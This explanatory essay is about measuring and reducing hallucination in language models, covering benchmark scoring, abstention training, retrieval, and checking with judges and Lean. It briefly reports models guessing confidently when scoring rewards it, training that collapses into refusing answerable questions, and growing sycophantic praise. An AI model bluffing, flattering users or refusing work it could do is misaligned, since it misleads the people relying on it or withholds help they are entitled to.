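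These results don't show how well probes work on the largest models. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* includes no tests on models with more than 400 billion parameters. Also, as models make fewer errors, a detector with the same error rates flags more correct answers for each error it catches. Suppose a detector catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 180 errors and 80 correct answers. If only 10 are wrong, it flags 9 errors and 99 correct answers, so blocking everything it flags would block 11 correct answers for each error.

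### Why a model may guess even if the signal is good

A model that can detect its own ignorance may still guess if training and testing reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that they usually do. Take a model that is 30% confident in an answer. Under right-or-wrong marking, answering has an expected score of 0.3 and abstaining scores 0, so the model should guess. With a confidence target of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the expected score from answering is

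0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

so it should abstain. At 90% confidence, answering is worth 0.6 points. (The 2025 paper misprints the three-point penalty as 2.) A test can create the same incentive by giving 0.75 points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. The 30% guess is then worth 0.3 points, against 0.75 for "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, scores replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4 while a "fair" reply containing hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so they are more likely to end up with models that guess. For example, OpenAI's older o4-mini has a higher accuracy score than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, 20.6% to 16.0%, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong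 answers.

More hallucination tests would not remove the pressure to guess if the main benchmarks still reward it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose changing those benchmarks, including tests of programming, so that each question states the penalty for a wrong answer. When the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher. Stating it makes the same policy best under every penalty, because a model should always answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the stated target. When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, which reversed their order.

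The argument identifies an incentive but does not measure how much guessing it causes. Companies also care about customers, who may punish errors that benchmarks do not count. Experiments that change the rewards or the instructions provide stronger evidence.

### Asking twice

A model's ignorance can also show in inconsistent answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, they tested a filter based on this inconsistency with four models on SimpleQA. The model answers each question twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they are inconsistent. The table shows results per 100 questions, with the number of wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

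| Model | Correct, no filter | Wrong, no filter | Correct, filter | Wrong, filter | Share of filtered answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 | 37% |

The filter removed roughly two to four wrong answers for each right one. It still lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who chose methods by accuracy would reject it, but it raised every model's score when the scoring deducted one point per error.

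Stating the penalty also helped without the filter. When the question included the rule that abstaining earned half a point, equivalent to a one-point penalty, GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. The models could therefore partly adjust their guessing to the penalty. But with confidence targets of 75% and 90%, all four models scored below zero without the filter, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score with a 90% target means that fewer than 90% of the answers the model gave were right.

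### Training models to abstain

Researchers have also tried to train models to abstain using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) traces the three-way reward, which scores right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, to 2019 work on question answering.

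*TruthRL* (2025) gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining by expressing uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. It used GRPO, a common method that generates a group of responses to the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Suppose a group of eight contains one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions. The average reward is (1 − 3)/8 = −0.25. An abstention scores 0, which is above average, so training makes abstaining more likely. With four right answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions, the average is +0.25, so training makes abstaining less likely. In general, the reward encourages abstention on questions that the model gets wrong more often than right.

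With a right-or-wrong reward, an abstention scores the same as an error and never scores above the average. In the *TruthRL* experiments, this reward quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while the three-way reward preserved a meaningful amount of it. This directly supports the incentive argument, because the two training methods differed in how they scored abstentions. According to *TIAR* (2026), the three-way reward reduced hallucination rates by 19.1%, which is useful but leaves most of the hallucinations in place.

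Other methods adjust the reward to each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and 1 − *p* for abstaining, where *p* is an estimate of how likely the agent is to answer that question correctly. If *p* is 30%, the reward is 0.7 for abstaining and averages 0.3 for answering. Abstaining has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is below 50%. A flat reward of 0.5 for abstaining would set the same threshold, but the gap between the two expected rewards would be half as large. The method also lowers the reward for abstaining if the agent starts to abstain too often, and raises it if the agent abstains too rarely. *TIAR* also adapts to the difficulty of each question, without requiring anyone to set an acceptable level of risk.

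### When training collapses into refusal

*KARL* (2026) found that a fixed three-way reward can lead a model into what it calls an "abstention trap", where the model abstains on questions it could have learned to answer. Early in training, many groups of responses contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. In such a group, abstaining always scores above average, so the model abstains more and more, and may do so before it has found the correct answers. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal, so no response beats the average and learning on that question stops.

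*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a theory of how collapse can disable both the reward signal and the penalty developers normally add for drifting too far from the original model, which could otherwise pull the model back. The paper presents this as a caveat to the programme of Kalai and colleagues, because training may fail to reach selective abstention even when a scoring rule makes it the best policy. *TruthRL* and others report success with three-way rewards, so collapse is not inevitable, and the risk depends on how training starts and proceeds.

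The paper's suggested repair resembles a method by Damani and colleagues (2025), in which the model always answers and also states its confidence. The reward has two parts. One is a point for a right answer, and the other is a penalty, the Brier score, equal to the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model states 30%, the expected reward is

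0.3 − (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²) = 0.09

If the model states 90% confidence, the expected reward is −0.27. Overstating confidence therefore lowers the reward. The reward also rises with the chance of being right, so the model still has an incentive to find better answers.

According to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, the weight on correctness must exceed the weight on calibration. A small example suggests why. If the Brier penalty counted twice as much as correctness, an honest 30% guess would have an expected reward of −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would score 0, so the model would score higher by giving useless but perfectly calibrated answers. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about calibration tests, on which a model that is always wrong and always reports zero confidence has no calibration error.

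Stated confidence is useful to users because someone other than the model can decide when to abstain. A medical service could withhold every answer below 95% confidence, while someone trying to remember the name of a film might want to see a 30% guess. This approach would work poorly for readers who ignore low-confidence warnings.

All of these methods may work less well when a model must abstain on subjects that its training questions did not cover. The probe results suggest that hallucination may leave different traces in different subjects. If so, a model that learns to respond to the traces on trivia questions may not respond to those on legal questions. Rewarding abstention on a wide range of subjects should help with common ones, but training rarely covers the subjects in the long tail.

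### The price in right answers

Gemini 4 Argon had a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, but Artificial Analysis found that its accuracy was five percentage points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's. The test results don't show how Google trained the model to decline, or whether the model withheld the missing facts or never had them. The comparison between GPT-5-mini's two conditions is cleaner because the model is the same. When it was more cautious, it gave about 56 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and about six fewer right ones.

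Whether that is a good trade depends on what users want. An assistant that declines 63 of 100 difficult questions may lose customers to one that always answers, even if most of the extra answers are wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that reducing hallucination often lowers accuracy, which discourages companies from adopting such methods. They also concede that people rarely state a confidence target in their questions. Training a model to obey a stated target doesn't determine what it should do when there is none.

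One reply is that the right amount of caution varies. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a made-up capacity limit for a lift could be dangerous. Developers could set different defaults for different products, and a model that responds to instructions would still guess for anyone who asked it to. A model also usually has options besides bluffing and saying "I don't know". If it is unsure of someone's exact birthday, it might still be able to say that it falls in autumn. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, all three invented an expansion, although asking for more context would have been more useful than a guess or a refusal. A reward that scores replies only as right, wrong or abstaining may discourage partial answers and requests for context, because it has no suitable category for them.

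### Errors that no threshold removes

A more serious objection is that abstention only removes errors that come with some sign of doubt. In the filter experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 still answered 54 of every 100 questions, and 20 of those answers were wrong even though the model had judged its two attempts consistent. More attempts per question would catch some of these errors, but not those the model makes every time. The Eiffel Tower example is an error of this kind, because the model has stored the wrong city.

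Guo and Li trace some of these errors to limited memory, which leaves a model as confident in certain falsehoods as in the facts. They cite earlier experiments in which models allowed to abstain still made confident errors and refused questions they should have answered. The theory can't show what share of a deployed model's confident errors comes from limited memory. A misfiring recognition circuit could produce similar errors about facts that the model has enough memory to store.

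Guo and Li's analysis also suggests a remedy. Further training on the facts that matter for a particular use can make a model devote more of its memory to them. This is better suited to a company with a fixed catalogue of products than to a general chatbot, for which retrieval is more promising because users may ask about anything.

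## Experiments with retrieval and independent checking

Many retrieval systems work roughly like this:

1. Before anyone asks a question, software splits a collection of documents into passages. It converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for passages with similar meanings.
2. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way, or the model writes a search query.
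3. The search returns the few passages that match best.
4. The software adds these passages to the prompt.
5. The model writes an answer, often with citations.

With web search, an ordinary search engine does the finding, and the model may read a page and then search again.

Errors can enter at several points. Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's AI assistant for the maximum daily dose of a drug for a child. The search might return the guideline for adults, which matches the question almost as well. It might return a web page that gives the wrong dose, and the model would then be wrong even if it repeated the page faithfully. Even with the right guideline, the model might copy a number from the wrong row of a table. Or it might give the right dose but cite a guideline that doesn't mention it, so the nurse couldn't use the citation to check the answer.

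These risks add up. If the search finds the right document 95% of the time, the document is accurate 99% of the time and the model reads it correctly 97% of the time, all three happen about 91% of the time. That leaves about nine failures per 100 questions, and a model that never misread anything would prevent only about three of them.

Retrieval already works well for short questions about well-documented facts. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. Answering from memory, GPT-5 gets only about half of the questions right. An estimated 3% of SimpleQA's official answers are wrong, so the score with web search has little room to improve.

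Tests of the reading step alone have also become too easy. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, ranks models by how often their summaries add claims that the supplied document doesn't contain. It rebuilt the test with a richer set of documents because the best models all had similarly high scores, though those scores don't show that the models had stopped adding claims.

### Hard questions with citations

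Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to stay difficult when a model can search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the questions on research papers come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. Another model acts as the user and asks two follow-up questions. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

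Outside programming, an automated judge samples five claims from each answer, finds the cited source and reads the relevant parts of its full text, including PDFs. A claim fails if the reference is wrong or the source does not support it, and the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. In one example, a model correctly cites the SimpleQA paper but says the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. For programming, the hallucination rate is the share of answers that invent at least one package, import or function call.

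| Hallucination rate (%) | Law | Research | Medicine | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate and helped GPT-5.2 less. In two cases the rate rose by two or three points with search, which could be chance.

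Search removed most of the bad references. On research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 39% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2. Claims that went beyond their source remained more common, falling from 84% to 30% for Claude and only from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues suspect this is because a paper's title appears on many web pages, while its details usually appear only in the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the tested models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, a limitation that ordinary engineering could fix. GPT-5.2 also cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, which probably explains some of the gap between them.

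Some failures also come from earlier turns in the conversation. In the subjects that required citations, models failed more often in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the bad references from the first turn reappeared afterwards. A model receives its earlier answers as part of the prompt, so an invented source can serve as evidence for later ones. In programming, the failure rate fell with each turn because conversations tended to narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function.

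Fan and colleagues also asked short questions about obscure artworks and papers, some real and some invented. Models abstained more often on the invented ones. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* describes real but obscure subjects as a "dangerous middle zone", where a model has seen just enough to attempt an answer. This fits the recognition circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which responds to familiar names. It also suggests a weakness in systems that let the model decide when to search, since a faintly familiar name may make it skip a search it needs.

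### How far to trust the 30%

A claim can fail even if it is true. A lawyer who described a rule correctly but cited the wrong case would also fail. That standard is reasonable for legal work, but it means these rates can't be compared with those from closed-book tests.

The judge also makes mistakes. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from research answers. The students agreed 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, and the judge agreed with their consensus 87.9% of the time. If the judge is wrong about 12% of claims in each direction, a system with no real failures would still have a measured failure rate of 12%, and a measured rate of 30% would correspond to a true rate of about 24%. Measured rates on HalluHard could therefore level off well above zero even if models kept improving.

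So far, more capable models have had lower hallucination rates. Without search or reasoning, the average rate was 85% for GPT-5-nano, 76% for GPT-5-mini, 72% for GPT-5 and 59% for GPT-5.2. More reasoning lowered the rate less consistently. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46% with no reasoning, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Longer reasoning tends to produce longer answers, which contain more claims that could be wrong.

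The two models in the table date from late 2025, and the leaderboard's summary lists them as the strongest configurations. The best scores on closed-book tests have risen substantially since then, so 30% is probably too high for the best systems of late 2026.

### Specialised medical models

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) found that general models typically hallucinated less than models trained on medical texts. The researchers gave seven medical tasks to seven general models and four medical ones. The median share of responses free of hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, scored 87.6%, and more than 97% when the researchers prompted it to reason step by step. MedGemma, a medical model, scored between 28.6% and 61.9%.

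The comparison suggests that a specialist label is a poor guide to reliability. It can't show that medical training does harm, because the two groups also differ in size and general ability.

Physicians who audited the remaining errors attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than missing knowledge. Retrieval would do little to prevent such errors. However, Kim and colleagues count logical inconsistency as hallucination, while Fan and colleagues deliberately exclude reasoning errors, so part of the difference in emphasis comes from how they define hallucination.

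### The arithmetic of checking

A system can also catch errors after the model makes them. With a perfect checker, a model that is right in 10% of its attempts needs ten attempts on average to get an answer accepted, and no error gets through.

Now suppose the checker still accepts every right answer but also passes 5% of wrong ones. Of 100 attempts, 10 are right and pass, and 90 are wrong, of which 4.5 pass. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

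4.5 / (10 + 4.5) = 31%

More attempts produce more accepted answers, but nearly a third of those answers are still wrong. To bring that share down to 1%, the checker could pass only about one in every 900 wrong answers.

The same checker performs very differently with other models:

| Share of attempts that are right | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1% | 83% |
| 10% | 31% |
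| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.6% |

A mediocre checker is therefore useful for improving the work of a reliable model, but it is bad at finding a rare success among many failures. Most attempts at a famous open problem fail, so repeated attempts need a checker that almost never passes an error.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has such a checker in Lean, a programming language for writing statements and proofs in enough detail that a small program, called the kernel, can check every step. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The next day, after several independent checks, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib,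 certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, used further computer checks to confirm both the result and a 76,000-line version posted on November 25.

Nobody had to read 17 million lines or trust Claude, because the kernel would have rejected any proof that contained a false step. The model could still hallucinate while producing the proof, but those errors could only waste time.

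noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a software company's guide to an earlier set of results, lists three things that the kernel leaves to people:

- **Axioms.** Mathlib rests on three standard axioms. An author can add others and thereby assume what needed proving. A single command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on.
- **Shortcuts.** The word "sorry" marks a gap in a proof, and Lean lets later steps build on it. Some commands also hand part of the checking to the compiler, a much larger program than the kernel, so readers have to trust more software.
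- **The statement.** The kernel checks that the proof proves the statement written in Lean. A person has to judge whether that statement means what the title claims.

The last point is the hardest to automate. The Riemann hypothesis is that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points on one vertical line in the complex plane. Mathematicians often introduce the function as an infinite sum, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ..., which has a finite value only in a region that contains no zeros. The hypothesis would be trivially true if stated for that region alone, and Lean would accept the proof.

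Mathematicians can guard against this by agreeing on the statement in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year before the proof, so readers could compare a claimed theorem with an independent statement. People then have to check only a short statement and the definitions it uses, instead of millions of lines.

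Those definitions take work to write, but later projects can reuse them. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants formalised the prime number theorem, a 19th-century result. They added intermediate results to Mathlib, which any Lean user can now use.

### Subjects without a proof checker

Lean's kernel can check a proof using only the proof itself, but checking a statement about a patient, a contract or a bookshop requires facts from outside the text. No general program can decide, for every piece of software, whether it is correct. Lean avoids that limit by checking a proof supplied to it.

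Programming falls between mathematics and medicine in how reliably answers can be checked. Running a program immediately exposes a call to a function that doesn't exist, provided the test reaches that line. But a test suite covers only the cases its author thought of, so a program can pass every test and still mishandle an input such as a surname with an apostrophe.

Elsewhere, the available checkers are people and other models. HalluHard's judge suggests how well a model with access to sources could filter claims. If 24 of 100 claims are unsupported and the judge misjudges 12% of both supported and unsupported claims, it would let through about three of the 24 unsupported claims and wrongly remove about nine of the 76 supported ones. Some unsupported claims would remain, but their share would fall from 24% to 4%, a large improvement for some extra searches.

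The judge is also a retrieval system. It reads a few sources per round of searching and keeps at most about 1,500 words of the most relevant text, so it can miss a footnote that settles the matter. The estimate also assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to those of the model it checks, but models often make the same mistakes.

### When models share mistakes

If nine judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right 98% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested voting with a panel of nine language models on 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, which no method of counting votes could correct. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

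The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the correlation. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The judges also shared a particular bias. On the items they all got wrong, about half of their mistaken verdicts were "contradiction", a label that was correct for only 16.5% of the whole set. Some of the 51 may be items with a wrong official label, on which good judges would be marked wrong together, but that would not remove the bias from the rest.

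Correlated mistakes would similarly reduce the benefit of adding a second checker to the earlier example. If two checkers each passed 5% of wrong answers and their mistakes were independent, both would pass only 0.25% of wrong answers, and 2% of accepted answers would be wrong instead of 31%. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.391, both would pass about 2.1% of wrong answers, and 16% of accepted answers would be wrong.

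Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, which limits their value as checks on each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. If each picked one of three wrong options at random, they would agree a third of the time. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time, but a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed 99.87% of the time. When two models' errors overlap this much, their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

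More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, which reduces the benefit of adding a second model. Better models still needn't be worse checkers, because they make fewer errors overall. Two models that are each wrong 1% of the time, always together, are both wrong 1% of the time, compared with 4% for two independent models with error rates of 20%.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) extends the question to 67 models and to any system that selects one of their answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model. If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, no selection method can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions. On open-ended mathematics and programming questions, β was above zero. Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models were 2.5 to 8.3 times too low, so a developer who tests models two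 at a time will underestimate how often they all fail.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, β was above zero when models had to write their own answers and close to zero when they chose from a list. With 67 models and four options, at least one model will nearly always pick the right answer, if only by luck, but the system still has to work out which model that is.

This ceiling limits how many questions a system can answer correctly, but the system can still avoid wrong answers by abstaining. When all the models are wrong in different ways, their disagreement is a good reason to abstain. But when they are wrong in the same way, as the Google and Writer models nearly always were, the system needs evidence from outside the models.

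### What limits the whole system

Adding retrieval and independent checking to a model still doesn't eliminate every error. Retrieval can't find a document that nobody has written, and a proof checker will accept a valid proof even if the user meant to state a different theorem.

These experiments make it much harder to defend the view that hallucination rates have a floor. In formal mathematics, a model that is usually wrong can be part of a system that almost never accepts an error. On short factual questions, search brings measured accuracy close to the limit set by errors in the test itself. HalluHard's higher hallucination rates fell with better models and with search, and at least one remaining cause, unreadable PDFs, has an obvious remedy. A floor could still exist for questions where all the accessible sources are wrong or every model shares the same misconception. None of these experiments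 measures how often users ask such questions.

The best-supported interpretation is that high reliability is expensive, though the expense has little to do with the scaling laws that Coveney and Succi rely on. If developers could keep adding independent checkers that each pass 5% of wrong answers, every new one would cut the accepted errors by a factor of 20, and high reliability would be cheap. Additional language models don't provide that independence. Better sources, laboratory tests and expert readers do, but they cost money, and much of the work has to be repeated for each question about a particular patient or contract.

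## Repeated tests of easy questions and old failures

Closed-book tests and HalluHard use hard questions, which a model may get wrong only because it lacks a fact. Brittleness is easier to see on questions that a model normally gets right, and two projects published in November 2026 looked for it there. Google DeepMind repeatedly asked models the same easy questions. Two Stanford researchers repeated the experiments behind 50 published findings about language models, many of them well-known failures, on newer models.

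### Sixteen right answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions, some of them about pictures. For one picture, the model has to count the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. For another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. Other questions involve simple sums, everyday physics or strict formatting rules. The model answers in a single turn, without tools.

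The questions form 136 families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes a family as one original question plus three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five scored as follows:

| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Single attempts (pass@1) | 96–98% |
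| At least one success in four attempts (family pass@4) | 100% |
| Consistent success (family pass^4) | 80.5–92.4%, average 85.8% |

Family pass^4 extends pass^k from one question to a family of variants. To pass, a model must succeed consistently across the variants and repeated runs. If that means all four questions in all four runs, a model needs 16 correct answers per family.

The published scores fit this reading better than a milder one that requires only one answer to each of the four questions. Under the milder reading, a model that is wrong 4% of the time could fail at most 16% of families, or 18% allowing for rounding, even if every error fell in a different family. But one of the top five models failed 19.5%.

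If a model is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all 16 answers in a family right is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%. It would then fail about 38 of the 136 families. The best model scored 92.4%, failing only about ten, so its errors must cluster. At a 2% error rate, about 44 of its 2,176 answers would be wrong, an average of roughly four per failed family.

Clustering means that most easy tasks are safer than the average suggests. The perfect scores on family pass@4 also show that the top five models can solve every family, even though they sometimes fail. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports a similar gap between what agents can do and what they do every time.

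Cheaper models can seem nearly as capable as expensive ones but be far less reliable. The largest gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 was 80.1 percentage points. All 12 models that Kelly and colleagues chose as representative scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4, but the lowest score among them on family pass^4 was 18.6%.

For the best model to pass 99% of families, its error rate on single attempts would have to fall from 2% to about 0.26% if its errors stayed as clustered as they are now, or to about 0.06% if they were independent. Both targets are demanding, but neither suggests a barrier.

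### Errors that recur and errors that come and go

A small project on harder questions also found that errors clustered on particular questions. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, put 2,336 questions from science, general-knowledge and mathematics tests to Claude Opus 5.5, four times each. The model got about 93% right on the first attempt, and roughly 97% of the questions were either always right or always wrong. If the model had the same 93% chance of answering each question correctly, only about 75% would have come out the same way all four times.

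We can estimate from these figures that the model missed about 6% of the questions every time, which would account for most of its errors. Some of those questions may have wrong official answers. Asking the rest again would not help, though another attempt would often help with Google DeepMind's easy questions.

NinjaHawk then picked 78 questions, aiming for ones that the model sometimes got right and sometimes missed, and asked them every day for a month. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten, differences small enough to be due to chance. The results suggest that the model's chance of success stayed about the same while individual answers varied randomly, so a user who saw it solve one of these problems on Monday and fail it on Tuesday would have little reason to conclude that the company had made the model worse.

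### Pictures are the main weakness

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Google DeepMind's exam. Extra reasoning before the answer helped much less on visual questions than on text and symbols, possibly because a model reasons about an internal representation of the picture. If that representation leaves out a detail, such as steam rising from a mug, more reasoning won't recover it. With text, the model can correct a mistake by spelling out a word or redoing a sum.

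If this is right, much of the remaining brittleness on easy questions is a weakness with images. Better image processing could reduce it, and so might a tool that lets the model enlarge part of a picture. The exam deliberately excludes tools to measure the model alone, so its results can't show how often a complete system would miscount the mugs.

### Questions chosen because a model failed them

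The exam's questions were chosen partly because models got them wrong, so it doesn't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built a pilot set of 500 prompts from widely shared social-media posts about elementary mistakes by new models. They sorted these prompts into 23 narrow skills and wrote new questions for each. Reviewers kept a question only if it was simple, relatable and shocking for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five existing models also had to answer it incorrectly at least once in four attempts.

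The last rule removes any easy question that all five models got right every time, which may be most easy questions. Including them would have raised the scores, so chatbots probably fail less often on ordinary easy questions than on this exam.

The rule is also loose, because one error among 20 answers (five models with four attempts each) is enough for a question to qualify. A question that every model gets right 99% of the time would still qualify 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). So the exam may mix real weak spots with questions that one model happened to miss once. Only the weak spots should keep producing errors when new models take the exam, which would add to the clustering.

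The filter used two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which could also affect the ranking. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first and its GPT-6.2 Sol second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If new models share some weaknesses with their developers' earlier models, the filter slightly disadvantaged Google and Anthropic. The choice of filter models has less effect on the gap between single-attempt and consistent success, because that gap compares each model with itself.

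The standard would also be hard for people to meet. A majority of people can answer the questions, but they can still make mistakes. Someone who answered each question correctly 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, would pass only 85% of the families, about the average of the top five models. People's mistakes presumably cluster too, so the real figure would be higher. Even so, a score below 100% doesn't by itself show that a model is less reliable than a person.

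### Research physics and coffee mugs

A month before the exam appeared, *TheoPhysEval* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 research-level calculations in theoretical physics right, for an average of less than $3 each. The problems were unpublished, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. The model ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and could search the literature and write scripts for numerical and symbolic work.

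Closely related models can do research physics and still miscount mugs, partly because the two tests work differently. The physicists chose well-defined calculations with checkable answers, while Google DeepMind chose questions that a model had already answered incorrectly. An agent with scripts can also test a formula numerically before it answers, but the exam allowed no similar check.

The two headline scores also measure different things, since one counts successes and the other requires an unbroken run of them. On single attempts, the best models get about 98% on the exam, the same as GPT-6 Astra's score in physics. If a physicist gave the agent 16 such calculations, and each had an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance of getting all 16 right would again be about 72%. Much of the apparent difference between the two subjects therefore comes from the scoring method.

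Some of the contrast is real, though. In 2–4% of their attempts on the exam, the best models still get a question wrong that a child could answer. Very few people who can do research physics would make such mistakes that often. How hard a task is for a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model, so a manager can't assume that a model that succeeds at a hard task will also succeed at one that looks easier.

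### Fifty findings, two years on

People often repeat stories about silly mistakes long after the models that made them have been retired. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) measured how long such findings last by repeating 50 widely cited ones, published between late 2022 and late 2025, with the same set-ups on 20 models from eight developers. The models were released between July 2024 and September 2026 and included large, small, open and closed ones.

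For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the size of the effect in successive models and compared its value on September 30, 2026 with the original result:

*e* = fitted effect in September 2026 / effect in the original paper

An *e* of 1 means that the effect is as strong as first reported, and 0 means that it has gone. A finding has "expired" if *e* is 0.2 or less. For example, if a paper reported that models made a mistake 50% of the time, the finding expires once the trend reaches 10%. After a finding expires, the mistake may still be common enough to matter, and the effect may remain strong in a particular model.

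| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, failing at arithmetic in other bases, missing facts in the middle of long documents, fabricating references, dropping right answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | The reversal curse, errors on two-step questions, invented package names, hallucinations in niche subjects, susceptibility to jailbreaks |
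| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Judges' preference for their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven random numbers |

The reversal curse is a failure to use a stored fact in the opposite direction. For example, a model may name an actor's mother correctly but fail to name that woman's son. Invented package names refer to software libraries that don't exist. HalluHard counts them as one type of error in programming.

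Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that expired findings lasted about 16 months on average. A tendency to reason for too long about simple arithmetic faded in six weeks, while a tendency to stereotype Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

The expired and weakened failures fit the theory of rare facts quite well. Failures have mostly disappeared on tasks that need only the prompt and a general method, such as counting letters, doing arithmetic in another base or finding a sentence in a long document. They have become less common but remain on tasks where the model must remember or look up a rare fact, such as the name of an obscure library or a detail from a niche subject. The reversal curse and two-step questions also depend on stored facts, which the model must retrieve in an unfamiliar direction or combine.

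These results are evidence against a high error floor for simple reasoning, but they are less clear evidence against one for rare knowledge. A reported failure that has weakened may still be falling towards zero or may be levelling off, and it is hard to tell which from about two years of models.

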